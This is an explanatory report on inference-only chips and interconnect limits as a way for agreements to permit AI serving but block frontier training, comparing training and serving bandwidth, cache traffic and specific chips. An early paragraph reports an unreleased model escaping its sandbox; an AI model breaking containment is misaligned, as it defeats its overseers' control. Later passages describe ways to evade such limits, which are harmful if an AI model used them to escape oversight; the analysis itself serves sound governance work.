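# Inference-only hardware and interconnect limits as a way to permit AI serving but not frontier training

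## What an inference-only limit is and what it relies on

An inference-only limit restricts computing hardware so that it can run finished AI models but is impractical for training new frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Most proposals for such limits concern agreements between states, though a national law could use them too. The limits address a problem of trust that arises when a state or company says it has stopped training frontier models but keeps serving customers with the same kind of chip it used for training. An outsider who sees a busy data centre cannot tell whether the chips are training models or serving them.

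Companies made several announcements of this sort in 2026. In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company paused training of its most capable models again in September. It resumed on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had delayed its next flagship model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities) by at least six weeks while smaller research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

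Rival states would be unlikely to accept each other's word that they had paused AI training. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, judges in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. An inference-only limit would let the data centres stay on.

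### Chips, clusters and the work they do

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, chiefly the multiplication of large tables of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. Each accelerator has its own fast memory, such as the 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's H100, which much of the literature uses as its standard unit. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read that memory. A server is a single machine, often with eight accelerators. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and a cluster is a large number of racks on one network. The links that carry data between accelerators are called the interconnect. "Scale-up" links run within a server or rack, and slower "scale-out" links run between them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give more than 100,000 H100s as an example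 of what a frontier developer uses for training.

The word "pod" has two meanings. Google uses it for a whole training supercomputer, and *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes five generations of these. Writers on verification use it for a much smaller group of chips, perhaps 128, with fast links to one another. Under an interconnect limit, a pod in this second sense has only slow links to anything outside it.

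A model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. At 16 bits each, they take up about 810 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory, so it cannot run the model at that precision (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). A single copy of a large model therefore often needs many chips with fast links among them, for both training and inference. The two differ in what data must pass between copies.

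Training changes the model's weights in steps. For most of Llama's pretraining, Meta ran about 128 copies of the model in parallel, each on a group of 128 H100s. In each step, every group received its own 16 passages of text, each 8,192 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). In a forward pass, the model predicted the next token at every position, and the chips compared the predictions with the real text to measure the error. A backward pass through the same layers then calculated which way and how far to move each weight to reduce the error. This set of corrections, called the gradient, is about as large as the model itself. The groups exchanged and averaged their gradients, then applied the same correction to every copy so that the copies stayed identical. Scher and Thiergart put the length of a step at 6.2 seconds.

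Inference uses only the forward pass. The chips first process the user's prompt, many tokens at once, and then generate the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass, in which the chips must read the weights from memory again, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed of generation. In the Llama figures that Scher and Thiergart use, 16 GPUs processed prompts at about 5,000 tokens a second and generated text at about 1,000. The weights don't change during inference, and each copy of the model can run independently of the others. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) stress this independence in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, noting that a group of chips serving a model takes in and outputs tokens, which amount to several orders of magnitude less data than the gradients exchanged in training.

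The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. By a common rule of thumb the forward pass costs two FLOP per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass costs about twice as much again, so that training takes six. One Llama step covered some 16 million tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9 weights) × (16 × 10^6 tokens) ≈ 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP

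A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. At Llama's training pace, a run of that size would take about 2.6 million steps, or half a year on the same 16,000 or so chips. Generating one token with the finished model takes about 8 × 10^11 operations.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that an agreement could set its threshold on total FLOP or on FLOP per second. It could also use total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export controls, which weights operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. Hardware limits restrict FLOP per second. A slow cluster will still reach any total if it runs for long enough, so these limits make frontier training very slow but not impossible. Scher and Thiergart aim for a slowdown of about a hundred times, which would stretch the half-year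 above to fifty years.

### The chip, the links and the number of chips

A limit on the chip itself would remove some ability that training needs. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years, in which factories would stop making training-capable chips and make inference-only ones instead. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the group, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training a model requires certain operations that the inference-only chip would restrict. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of the same group, describes the most extreme version, a circuit with the design and weights of one approved model built into it. Google describes the sixth generation of its TPU as focused on inference, but that focus does not by itself stop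 anyone from training on the chip.

An interconnect limit caps how fast data can enter or leave a pod of chips, without changing the chips themselves. In Scher and Thiergart's illustration, chips inside a pod communicate at 400 gigabits a second or more, while traffic with the outside is limited to 1 megabit a second in each direction. Operators could retrofit the cap to chips already in use by changing the networking equipment.

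The remaining option is to limit how many chips can connect at high speed. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. The first is a fixed set, a pod of chips chosen in advance with only slow links to the outside, which limits both the number of chips in the pod and the speed of its outside connections. The second is an adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, exchanges data only with chips whose identity it can confirm, and connects to no more of them than a regulator has authorised.

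Limits on links have been proposed more often than limits on a chip's arithmetic. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Five include restrictions on bandwidth or latency (the delay on a link), and two would restrict the speed or numerical precision of the chip's arithmetic.

### Physical limits, rules and monitoring

All of these differ from a rule about use, which forbids training on hardware that can still do it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one such rule, a temporary pause during which companies would have to use all their computing power for inference. A rule like this is simple to write and requires no new equipment, but users can break it. O'Gara and colleagues give a small commercial precedent in which buyers of Nvidia's gaming chips have connected large numbers of them to train AI, in breach of the company's terms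 of service.

Monitoring adds a way to find out how chips are being used. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and auditors to check the reports. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, discusses checks that monitored chips run only permitted models, for instance by repeating a sample of their work and comparing the results. Inference-only verification is easily confused with inference-only hardware. Chips under this kind of verification could still begin training at any time, and the safeguard is that someone would notice, whereas a physical limit is supposed to hold even without monitoring.

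In practice, monitoring and limiting can use the same threshold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype monitor on two servers with two GPUs each, in which a program counted the data passing between the servers and raised an alarm when traffic stayed above about 1 megabyte a second. They also propose enforcing that figure as a ceiling, which would make it an interconnect limit. They concede that whoever owns the machines could trivially falsify a software-only version. A limit built into equipment also needs checking, and Scher and Thiergart would use cameras and random inspections for this. The inspectors would look at cables and switches and would not need to see the code, data or weights, which developers most want to keep secret.

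### The argument in five premises

Ansari (2026) complains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that policy proposals invoke hardware mechanisms that engineers have largely not examined. The argument for inference-only limits depends on five engineering claims, all of which must hold. These claims concern only chips that the parties know about, so no limit covers a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, finding hidden facilities will become hopeless before the other parts of enforcement do.

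1. Frontier training needs something that serving does not. For an interconnect limit this is the fast exchange of data among thousands of chips, which O'Gara and colleagues call essential under current techniques. For an inference-only chip it is a set of operations or a capacity of the chip itself. The premise is false if large commercial serving systems turn out to need the same thing to a similar degree, a possibility that Sarbakysh and Moskvin, with their four GPUs, could not exclude.

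2. Hardware can withhold that thing without ruining serving. Even a pod that only serves must sometimes load a new model, and at 1 megabit a second Llama would take about 75 days to arrive. Scher and Thiergart would therefore open the fast link occasionally, say once every 48 hours. They also worry about models that produce images and video, whose outputs are much larger than text. Evidence against the premise would be that the restricted hardware cannot serve leading models at a tolerable price and speed, or that the exceptions which serving requires are wide enough to train through.

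3. Training has no cheap way to do without it. Researchers have worked for years on low-communication training, in which groups of chips train one model while exchanging data rarely or in compressed form. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists distributed training among the pathways by which governments could lose the option to restrain AI development. A frontier-scale run on restricted chips or over restricted links, at a cost in time and money that a determined state would accept, would refute this premise.

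4. The training that the limit blocks is the kind that matters. Interconnect limits suit pretraining best. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI largely assume larger pretraining runs to be the road to greater ability, just as companies were turning to "reasoning" at the time of inference. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, consists mostly of inference, and Scher and Thiergart foresee that the cost of training could one day lie mainly in generating synthetic data. Models that already exist are a further difficulty: if some of them are dangerous, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) observes, governance has to turn to inference, and limits on training lose much of their relevance. The premise fails if developers can get dangerous new abilities from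 the methods that the limit leaves open, or from models that they already have.

5. Nobody can lift the limit quickly and unseen. The time needed to turn a serving fleet into a working training cluster is its conversion time. Scher and Thiergart count the ease of switching network equipment back as a merit, since the parties may later want to resume training safely, and also as a weakness, since a government that changes its mind could do the same. A limit manufactured into the chip would be harder to undo, but the older training-capable chips would still exist, and the plan for a hardwired pause has to phase them out. Secret evasion might need less than a full conversion: O'Gara and colleagues describe an attack in which a few compromised devices act as a bridge and carry averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. The premise is false if an operator could restore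 the missing capacity, by whatever route, in less time than the other parties need to notice and respond.

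## How much data chips must exchange in training and in inference

Training and serving both need fast links among the chips that hold one copy of a large model. The first premise therefore depends on how far beyond those chips the fast links must extend in training. How engineers divide the work among chips determines this. They have four main methods and usually combine several.

### Four ways to divide the work

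In data parallelism, groups of chips each train a full copy of the model and average their gradients. Meta used 128 such groups to train Llama 3.1. Once per step, each group sends an amount of data about as large as the model and receives about the same amount, an exchange that has no equivalent in serving.

Tensor parallelism splits the tables of numbers inside each layer across chips. Each chip does part of every multiplication, and the chips must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. This exchange happens in every layer for every token and needs the fastest links available, so engineers normally keep tensor parallelism inside a server or rack.

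Pipeline parallelism splits the model by depth, so each group of chips holds a set of consecutive layers. For each token, one group sends the next a list of numbers called an activation, which is 16,384 numbers long for Llama. During training, corrections of the same size also go back the other way. Data moves between groups only where the model is split, so this method can run over slower links between servers.

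Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Experts are alternative blocks within a layer. Most layers of such a model contain many of them, and a router picks a few for each token. The DeepSeek-V3.2-style model in *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) has 256 experts in each of 58 layers and uses eight per layer for each token. The chips send each token's activation to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. The router makes a new choice for every token at each of these layers, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains, so the chips must repeat the exchange at each one.

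Sarbakysh and Moskvin observe that tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism link dozens or low hundreds of chips in both training and inference. Engineers normally build training clusters of many thousands of chips by joining such groups with data parallelism.

### Two estimates of the gap

The case for an interconnect limit between such groups rests largely on a calculation by Scher and Thiergart for Llama 3.1 405B, in pods of 128 H100s. On the training side, each pod must send and receive a full gradient at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight in every step of 6.2 seconds:

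(405 × 10^9 weights × 2 bytes) ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 gigabytes a second, each way

On the serving side only tokens enter and leave. Llama has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. If 16 chips read 5,000 tokens of prompt a second, then 128 chips read 40,000:

(40,000 tokens a second × 17 bits) ÷ 8 ≈ 85 kilobytes a second

The training figure is about 1.5 million times the serving figure. Some of the assumptions behind this ratio make it smaller. The serving figure assumes that chips only read prompts, which they do about five times faster than they write answers, and that nobody compresses the tokens. Other assumptions make the ratio less reliable or too large. Scher and Thiergart extrapolated the serving speed of a 128-chip pod from a test on 16 chips, which they call a major source of error. They also assumed that chips exchange the gradient at full precision in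 every step, although they estimate that low-communication training might cut that traffic by a factor of 10,000.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin repeated the calculation in July 2026 for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights. Its gradient is 1.34 terabytes. With a step of ten seconds, which they offer only as an order of magnitude, a group of chips would exchange about 134 gigabytes a second in each direction. They add the two directions and round down to 10^11 bytes a second. For serving, they assume a unit of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token, which gives about 1.4 megabytes a second. Training would therefore need roughly 70,000 to 190,000 times as much bandwidth as serving, depending on the rounding.

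It is roughly a tenth of the Llama gap or less, although the training traffic hardly differs. Nearly all of the change comes from faster serving. The Llama pod handles 40,000 tokens a second and the DeepSeek unit 720,000, with little more than half as many chips. DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token, and the chips are newer. In general:

gap = (weights × bytes per weight ÷ step time) ÷ (chips × tokens per second per chip × bytes per token)

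Faster serving narrows the gap, and so does a longer training step. Published speeds are both above and below the assumed 10,000 tokens. DeepSeek's service generated 1,850 tokens a second per chip on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). vLLM, an open-source serving project, reports 2,200 on the H200, a later chip with more memory. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports much higher speeds on a newer system that joins 72 chips in one rack. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, each chip read 26,156 tokens a second or wrote 13,386. If all 72 chips read prompts at that speed, they would take in 3.8 megabytes a second, and the one-way gradient flow would still be about 35,000 times larger. Long prompts slow serving. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72*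 (2026) reports at most 226 tokens a second per chip for prompts of 128,000 tokens and answers of 8,000.

The gap is much smaller if a violator connects the pods using pipeline parallelism. Suppose each pod holds a Llama-sized block of layers from a much deeper model and processes 131,072 tokens in 6.2 seconds, as Meta's groups did. Each pod must pass on about 4.3 gigabytes of activations per step, or 0.7 gigabytes a second each way. This is about 190 times less traffic than the gradients require, but still about 15,000 times more than the tokens themselves. Scher and Thiergart rely on a margin of at least 1,000 times here, and they warn that sparser designs might compress the activations much further.

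### The traffic inside a serving unit

Both estimates count only the tokens that enter and leave the serving unit. Counting the traffic between chips inside the unit changes the comparison greatly. In the model from *Think Before You Grid-Search*, each token visits eight experts in each of 58 layers, making 464 round trips. The developer's own report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says each trip sends one byte for every number in the activation on the way out and two bytes on the way back. If the activation has some 7,000 numbers, a single token causes about 10 megabytes of traffic, though the token itself takes up two bytes. At the 1,850 tokens a second of DeepSeek's own service, each chip would move around 18 gigabytes a second.

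*DeepSeek-V4* also states what link speed would be enough. Chips can exchange data for one set of experts while computing another, and the exchange adds no time if each gigabyte a second of link speed serves no more than 6.1 trillion operations a second of computing. A chip working at 1,000 trillion operations a second would thus need about 160 gigabytes a second for itself, while a whole pod of 128 chips needed only 131 to exchange Llama's gradients. The 160 is an upper figure, because chips seldom run at full speed while generating text. Even so, a limit on links between the chips of one serving unit would severely impair the serving of these models well before it stopped data-parallel training. The limit can therefore only work on links that leave the unit, and its effectiveness depends on how large the unit must be.

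The largest published units are for serving DeepSeek-V3. In DeepSeek's H800 service, 32 chips formed a unit for reading prompts and 144 formed a unit for generating text. Each of the 144 held two of the model's 256 experts, plus one expert that every token uses. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) cites a larger layout of 320 chips for generating text with DeepSeek-V3. Its own model, Step-3, needed 32 because its designers put the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, on different chips from the experts. LMSYS served DeepSeek on 96 H100s in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025).

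More recent systems are smaller. *BatchGen* (2026), a system for jobs that can wait, ran DeepSeek-R1 on up to 128 chips, but its gains levelled off beyond 64 because the traffic among experts kept growing, so the 128 chips were run as two separate units of 64. *ISER-MoE* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, inside a single 72-chip rack. Groups of eight chips read the prompts and one group of 16 or 32 generated the text, for a total of 40 to 56 chips. Now that racks can join 72 chips at full speed, one unit no longer has to be spread over a room of servers.

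Larger clusters still have some advantages. In a simulation of 144 chips, *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) compared four clusters of 36, two of 72 and one of 144. Text generation was faster in larger clusters, while prompt reading did better with the experts spread over fewer chips. A cap of 72 would therefore slow serving for some operators, but none of these results suggests that efficient serving needs thousands of chips on fast links.

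### The stored attention state

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their experiments leave out the key-value (KV) cache, a standard part of serving. As a model reads a prompt, it stores a set of numbers in this cache for each token in each layer, then uses them when processing later tokens. The cache matters to an interconnect limit because large services often move it from the chips that made it to other chips.

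It travels because reading and generating strain different parts of a chip. Prompt reading depends mostly on arithmetic and generation on memory bandwidth, so operators give them to separate groups of chips, an arrangement called prefill-decode disaggregation. The reading chips must then deliver the cache to the generating chips. For the common attention designs, *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) gives its size as:

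2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the key-value cache takes up about 330 kilobytes per prompt token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a prompt of 4,096 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, which is still 35,000 times the size of the token itself, at two bytes.

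In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), researchers at Tsinghua University and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, measured how fast a group of eight H200s produces this data. MiniMax-M2.5, which has a conventional cache, produced nearly 60 gigabits a second on prompts of 32,000 tokens. Hybrid models, in which only a minority of layers keep a cache that grows with the prompt, produced about 3 to 8 gigabits a second. The table scales these rates up to 128 chips and converts them to bytes for comparison with the Llama pod.

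| What leaves a group of 128 chips | Gigabytes a second | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B gradients | 131 | Scher and Thiergart |
| MiniMax-M2.5 cache (conventional) | 120 | *Prefill-as-a-Service* |
| Qwen3-235B cache (conventional) | 67 | *Prefill-as-a-Service* |
| Qwen3.5-397B cache (hybrid) | 17 | *Prefill-as-a-Service* |
| Ring-2.5-1T cache (hybrid) | 5 | *Prefill-as-a-Service* |
| Llama 3.1 405B tokens | 0.000085 | Scher and Thiergart |

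The gap of 1.5 million therefore almost disappears for one ordinary way of serving a conventional model. A pod that only read prompts for MiniMax-M2.5 would send out almost as much data as a pod training Llama. The cache flows only from the pods that read prompts to those that generate text, whereas gradients flow both ways, but measuring only the volume of data leaving a pod would not reveal this difference. Hybrid models restore part of the gap, but even Ring-2.5-1T's cache amounts to some 60,000 times the token traffic on which Scher and Thiergart based their limit.

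Developers are shrinking the cache. At a context of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs a tenth of the cache of DeepSeek-V3.2. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the main part of the cache, which covers the whole context, is down to 890 bytes per token. If a 72-chip unit read 720,000 tokens a second and passed on 890 bytes for each, it would send 640 megabytes a second, about 450 times the volume of the tokens themselves. Compressing the cache before sending it can reduce the volume further. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports a twentyfold cut, though the tests used small models and reading took 12 to 30 per cent longer.

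Longer prompts and AI agents push the traffic up again. *OasisKV* (2026) points out that with a conventional handover, traffic grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. Agents make this worse because they work in many turns, each of which adds a little to a long history. In the coding sessions that *ISER-MoE* replayed, about 95 per cent of the cache came from earlier turns. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), DeepSeek and Moonshot's system Mooncake nonetheless send the full cache at every turn, to a generating group chosen by how busy it is. For a history of 100,000 tokens at 70 kilobytes per token, that is 7 gigabytes per turn. *Topology-Aware Data Movement* argues that smaller caches won't remove the problem, because a link of a given speed will then have to carry more requests.

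An operator can avoid most of this traffic across the boundary by keeping both stages in one pod. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro system in *ISER-MoE* had its readers and generators in the same rack. Some services don't need to separate the stages. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) notes that separation can be counterproductive on one or a few servers, and that it helps less with small models or long answers. Giving up separation everywhere would be expensive, since SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, finds that combining it with widely spread experts can considerably improve performance per dollar. A pod of 72 chips is large enough to do both.

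The operator could no longer move conversations freely between pods. Each session would have to return to the pod that holds its cache, and any disks that store caches between turns would have to be in that pod too. DeepSeek keeps the main part of the cache for at least 72 hours, which requires a lot of storage. Even when a system tries to keep each session in one place, the cache is sometimes missing from the memory of the generating chips. *An Optical KV Cache Network* describes a modelled replay in which this happened on 7.6 per cent of turns. If the cache is in another pod, the new pod can receive the conversation's text, which is tiny, and process it all again. If 95 per cent of the session's history was already stored, the new pod has to process about twenty times as much text for that turn.

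A strict limit would also rule out serving across data centres. Moonshot and Tsinghua propose to read long prompts on fast chips at one site and generate the answers on cheaper chips at another. In their case study, 32 H200s sent an average of 13 gigabits a second to the second site, and the design served about 15 per cent more requests than a uniform cluster of equal cost. The researchers calculated these results from measured speeds of the parts, not from live service. The 15 per cent figure suggests that an operator who wanted this design would lose a modest amount of capacity if a pod boundary ruled it out.

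Images and video add to the traffic that must cross the boundary under any layout. A one-megabyte picture contains as much data as half a million text tokens at two bytes each. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's small tests, image generation came closest to their ceiling, while video stayed lower because each clip took so long to compute. Models that read pictures also need an image encoder, which DeepSeek runs for V4.1-Flash on separate units from those that read prompts and those that generate text. The processed images would then travel between units as well, unless all three stages shared a pod.

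### Whether a serving pod is large enough to train in

The first premise holds if the boundary encloses everything that one serving unit needs. According to published evidence, a unit serving one of the largest open models needs about 40 to 150 chips, though the 320-chip layout for DeepSeek-V3 is an outlier. Little is public about how the leading American companies serve their models, which may be larger. A frontier training cluster has a hundred or a thousand times as many chips as a serving unit and needs fast links among all of them.

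The limit does nothing to stop training inside the pod, where the links are as fast as ever. At the pace of Llama's training, a single pod of 128 H100s would take about 65 years to reach 10^26 operations, which is no threat. Smaller runs are another matter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 billion weights per token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 32 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token:

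6 × (13 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

One 128-chip pod could do that in about 19 months if it worked as efficiently as Meta's did, and newer chips would need less time. In DeepSeek's own tests, after further training and at maximum reasoning effort, this model was comparable on reasoning tasks to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, leading systems at the end of 2025.

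## Chips built for inference and whether they can train

An inference-only chip has to lack something that training needs, unlike a chip that is restricted only in how it links to others. Several companies already sell inference chips, but the label usually means that a chip serves models cheaply. It may still be able to train them. Scher and Thiergart warn that not all of today's inference-specialised chips are limited enough to show that their owner isn't training.

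### What training requires of a chip

In the forward pass, each layer multiplies a table of activations, X, by a table of weights, W. The backward pass needs two more multiplications for each of these:

- forward: Y = X × W
- error passed to the layer below: dX = dY × Wᵀ
- correction to the weights: dW = Xᵀ × dY

Here dY is the error from the layer above, and ᵀ marks a table with its rows and columns swapped. All three lines are the same kind of operation, but the last multiplies two tables that both change with the data. Serving requires this too, because attention layers compare each new token with the keys in the cache. A chip that could multiply data only by stored weights would therefore be unable to compute the last line or serve today's language models.

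Training also needs more memory than serving. Adam, a common optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights), keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. In a standard arrangement, each weight needs two bytes for the working copy, two for the gradient, four for a higher-precision copy and four for each average, for a total of 16 bytes. Serving needs one byte per weight with 8-bit weights, or half a byte with 4-bit weights.

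| Llama 3.1 405B | Bytes per weight | Gigabytes | 80-gigabyte chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving at 4 bits | 0.5 | 203 | 3 |
| Serving at 8 bits | 1 | 405 | 6 |
| Training with Adam | 16 | 6,480 | 81 |

These figures leave out activations, which the chips must keep during training from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. Llama has 126 layers, and storing only the input to each layer for one passage of 8,192 tokens takes about 34 gigabytes. The chips can recalculate the other activations during the backward pass, which adds about a third to the arithmetic.

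A cap on memory would hurt the serving of long conversations at least as much as training, because serving chips have to hold the KV cache as well as the model's weights. Llama 3 70B needs 1,120 gigabytes for training, at 16 bytes per parameter, and only 70 for its weights when served at 8 bits. Serving 128 conversations at once adds a cache of about 170 gigabytes if each conversation has 4,096 tokens. If each has 32,768, the cache grows to about 1,370 gigabytes, more than the whole training state. This objection is weaker for newer models. At the 890 bytes per token of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main part of the cache for the longer conversations would take less than 4 gigabytes. Even then, a memory cap would only raise the number of chips that a training run needs, because operators can divide the training state among as many chips as they like.

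### Whether low precision prevents training

Training needs more precise numbers than serving because each step changes a weight by a tiny fraction of its value. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart. If a chip adds 0.001 to a weight of 1 and rounds the result, the weight stays at 1. The standard arrangement prevents this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. Serving doesn't change the weights, and many models still work well at 8 or 4 bits, so a chip with only low-precision arithmetic looks like a natural inference-only design.

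The updates are a tiny share of the work, however. In one Llama step, the cluster performs about 100 million operations for each weight (six for each of 16 million tokens), while Adam needs perhaps 20 to update it. An ordinary processor in the server could do the updates at full precision. If 128 chips share one copy of the model, each chip would send the processor about 6.3 gigabytes of gradients per step and receive the same amount back in new weights. Over a 6.2-second step, that is about a gigabyte a second each way, well within what a server's internal connections carry. To prevent this, a designer would have to restrict the chip's connection to its own server, which is a limit on links rather than on the chip itself.

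In training, the multiplications tolerate low precision better than the weight updates do. DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3 with most of its multiplications in 8-bit numbers and kept the sensitive parts at higher precision. A chip with only 4-bit multipliers could build an 8-bit multiplication from four 4-bit ones, or a 16-bit multiplication from sixteen, as long as it adds up the results at higher precision, which serving also requires. A precision limit might therefore make training 4 to 16 times slower, compared with the 100 times that Scher and Thiergart want from an interconnect limit. Better methods for training at low precision would reduce the slowdown further.

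### Amazon's Inferentia2

Amazon's Inferentia2 is labeled an inference chip but has everything that training needs from a chip. It has the same processing core, NeuronCore v2, as the company's first training chip, Trainium, according to AWS's *Neuron Hardware*. Each Inferentia2 has 32 gigabytes of fast memory. AWS's *Inferentia2 Architecture* also lists 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, direct links between chips and support for operations that customers write themselves.

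Rand (2023), in *Deep Studying Coaching on AWS Inferentia*, trained a small image-recognition model on Trainium and Inferentia2 chips. Trainium was faster, but Inferentia2 gave about 39 per cent better performance for its price on the smallest machines, which have two cores. The difference Rand noted between the chips is that Inferentia2 chips connect in a ring, while Trainium chips connect in a grid. The ring could slow the exchange of gradients.

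In *AI Model Optimization on AWS Inferentia and Trainium*, Rand later raised the training speed of a similar model on Inferentia2 from 252 to 1,093 images a second by changing only software settings. Most of the gain came from sending data to the chip in larger blocks. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic made training slower, and Rand cautions that 8-bit training can also be less stable. Both tests used random images, so they measured how fast the chip could run training steps, not whether the model learned.

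According to AWS, the largest Inferentia2 machine has 384 gigabytes of accelerator memory. At 16 bytes per weight, it could hold the training state of a model with about 24 billion weights, not counting activations. Its practical limit is speed. In December 2024, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) of SemiAnalysis judged that machines with Inferentia2 or the first Trainium had not been competitive for frontier models in either training or inference, so these chips would be of little use to an agreement meant to permit serving but not frontier training.

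### Apple's Neural Engine

Apple's Neural Engine, part of the processors in its phones and computers, is harder to train on. Apple gives developers access to it only for inference. Compiling a program into the engine's own instructions also fixes the model's weights, so a training step cannot simply change them.

Kumaresan (2026), in *Orion*, got around both restrictions through undocumented parts of Apple's software. At first, each training step meant recompiling 60 pieces of the program, which took 4.2 seconds, or 84 per cent of the running time. Kumaresan then found a way to change the weights without recompiling, by unloading the program, overwriting the weight files on disk and loading the program again, which took about half a second. A language model with 110 million weights then completed 1,000 training steps in 22 minutes.

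The engine ran the forward pass and sent the errors back through the layers, but the computer's ordinary processor calculated the corrections to the weights and ran the Adam optimiser. Calculating those corrections takes about a third of the arithmetic in training, so this division would work badly for a large model. But ANEForge's *Training on the ANE* describes software that runs both passes and the optimiser's update on the engine. A third project, *ANE Training*, describes itself as a "weekend research hack" and concludes that the barrier was always software support, not the hardware.

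These experiments are tiny, since Llama 3.1 405B has about 3,700 times as many weights as Kumaresan's model. They provide little evidence about the cost of training a frontier model on such hardware, but they show that individual developers, who have far fewer resources than a state, can bypass a chipmaker's software restriction.

### Groq, Google and Etched

Groq's chips differ more from a GPU. Nvidia licensed the start-up's technology in December 2025, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* (2026), and has built it into a rack of 256 chips called Groq 3 LPX. Each chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM, a very fast memory built into the chip, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of slower memory. The Groq chip can read its SRAM at 150 terabytes a second, which suits text generation.

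The chips' small memory is an obstacle to training, since a whole rack has only 128 gigabytes of SRAM. Four racks could hold Llama 3.1 405B for serving at 8 bits, but its training state would fill 51 racks, or about 13,000 chips. Software could reduce that number by moving part of the training state to the host processors' memory. Each group of eight chips has a host with up to 128 gigabytes of ordinary memory, according to preliminary specifications reported by ServeTheHome, so the hosts in one rack have up to about 4,100 gigabytes. The hosts of two racks could hold the exact copies of the weights and Adam's averages, which take up 4,860 gigabytes. The working weights and gradients would then need the SRAM of 13 racks. Both the 51-rack and 13-rack figures exclude activations. Such a cluster might be slow and costly, but its memory would not make training impossible.

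A rigid schedule might be a better barrier. Scher and Thiergart suggest that some existing inference chips may be of little use for training because they run operations in a fixed order and lack operations needed for the backward pass. They expect a highly competent state to work around this, for instance by sending the missing operations to other chips or approximating them. The buyer of a Groq 3 rack would have other chips nearby, because Nvidia designed the racks to work alongside its Rubin GPUs, and both kinds of chip compute parts of every layer.

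Google split its eighth-generation TPU into the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, as SiliconANGLE's *Two new TPUs to power the next wave of AI training* (2026) reported in April. According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the company sized the 8i's SRAM for the KV caches of reasoning models and arranged the links between chips to suit such models' communication patterns. Neither choice removes anything that a backward pass needs. Customers have a commercial reason to train on the 8t instead, but an inspector could not rely on that to rule out training on the 8i.

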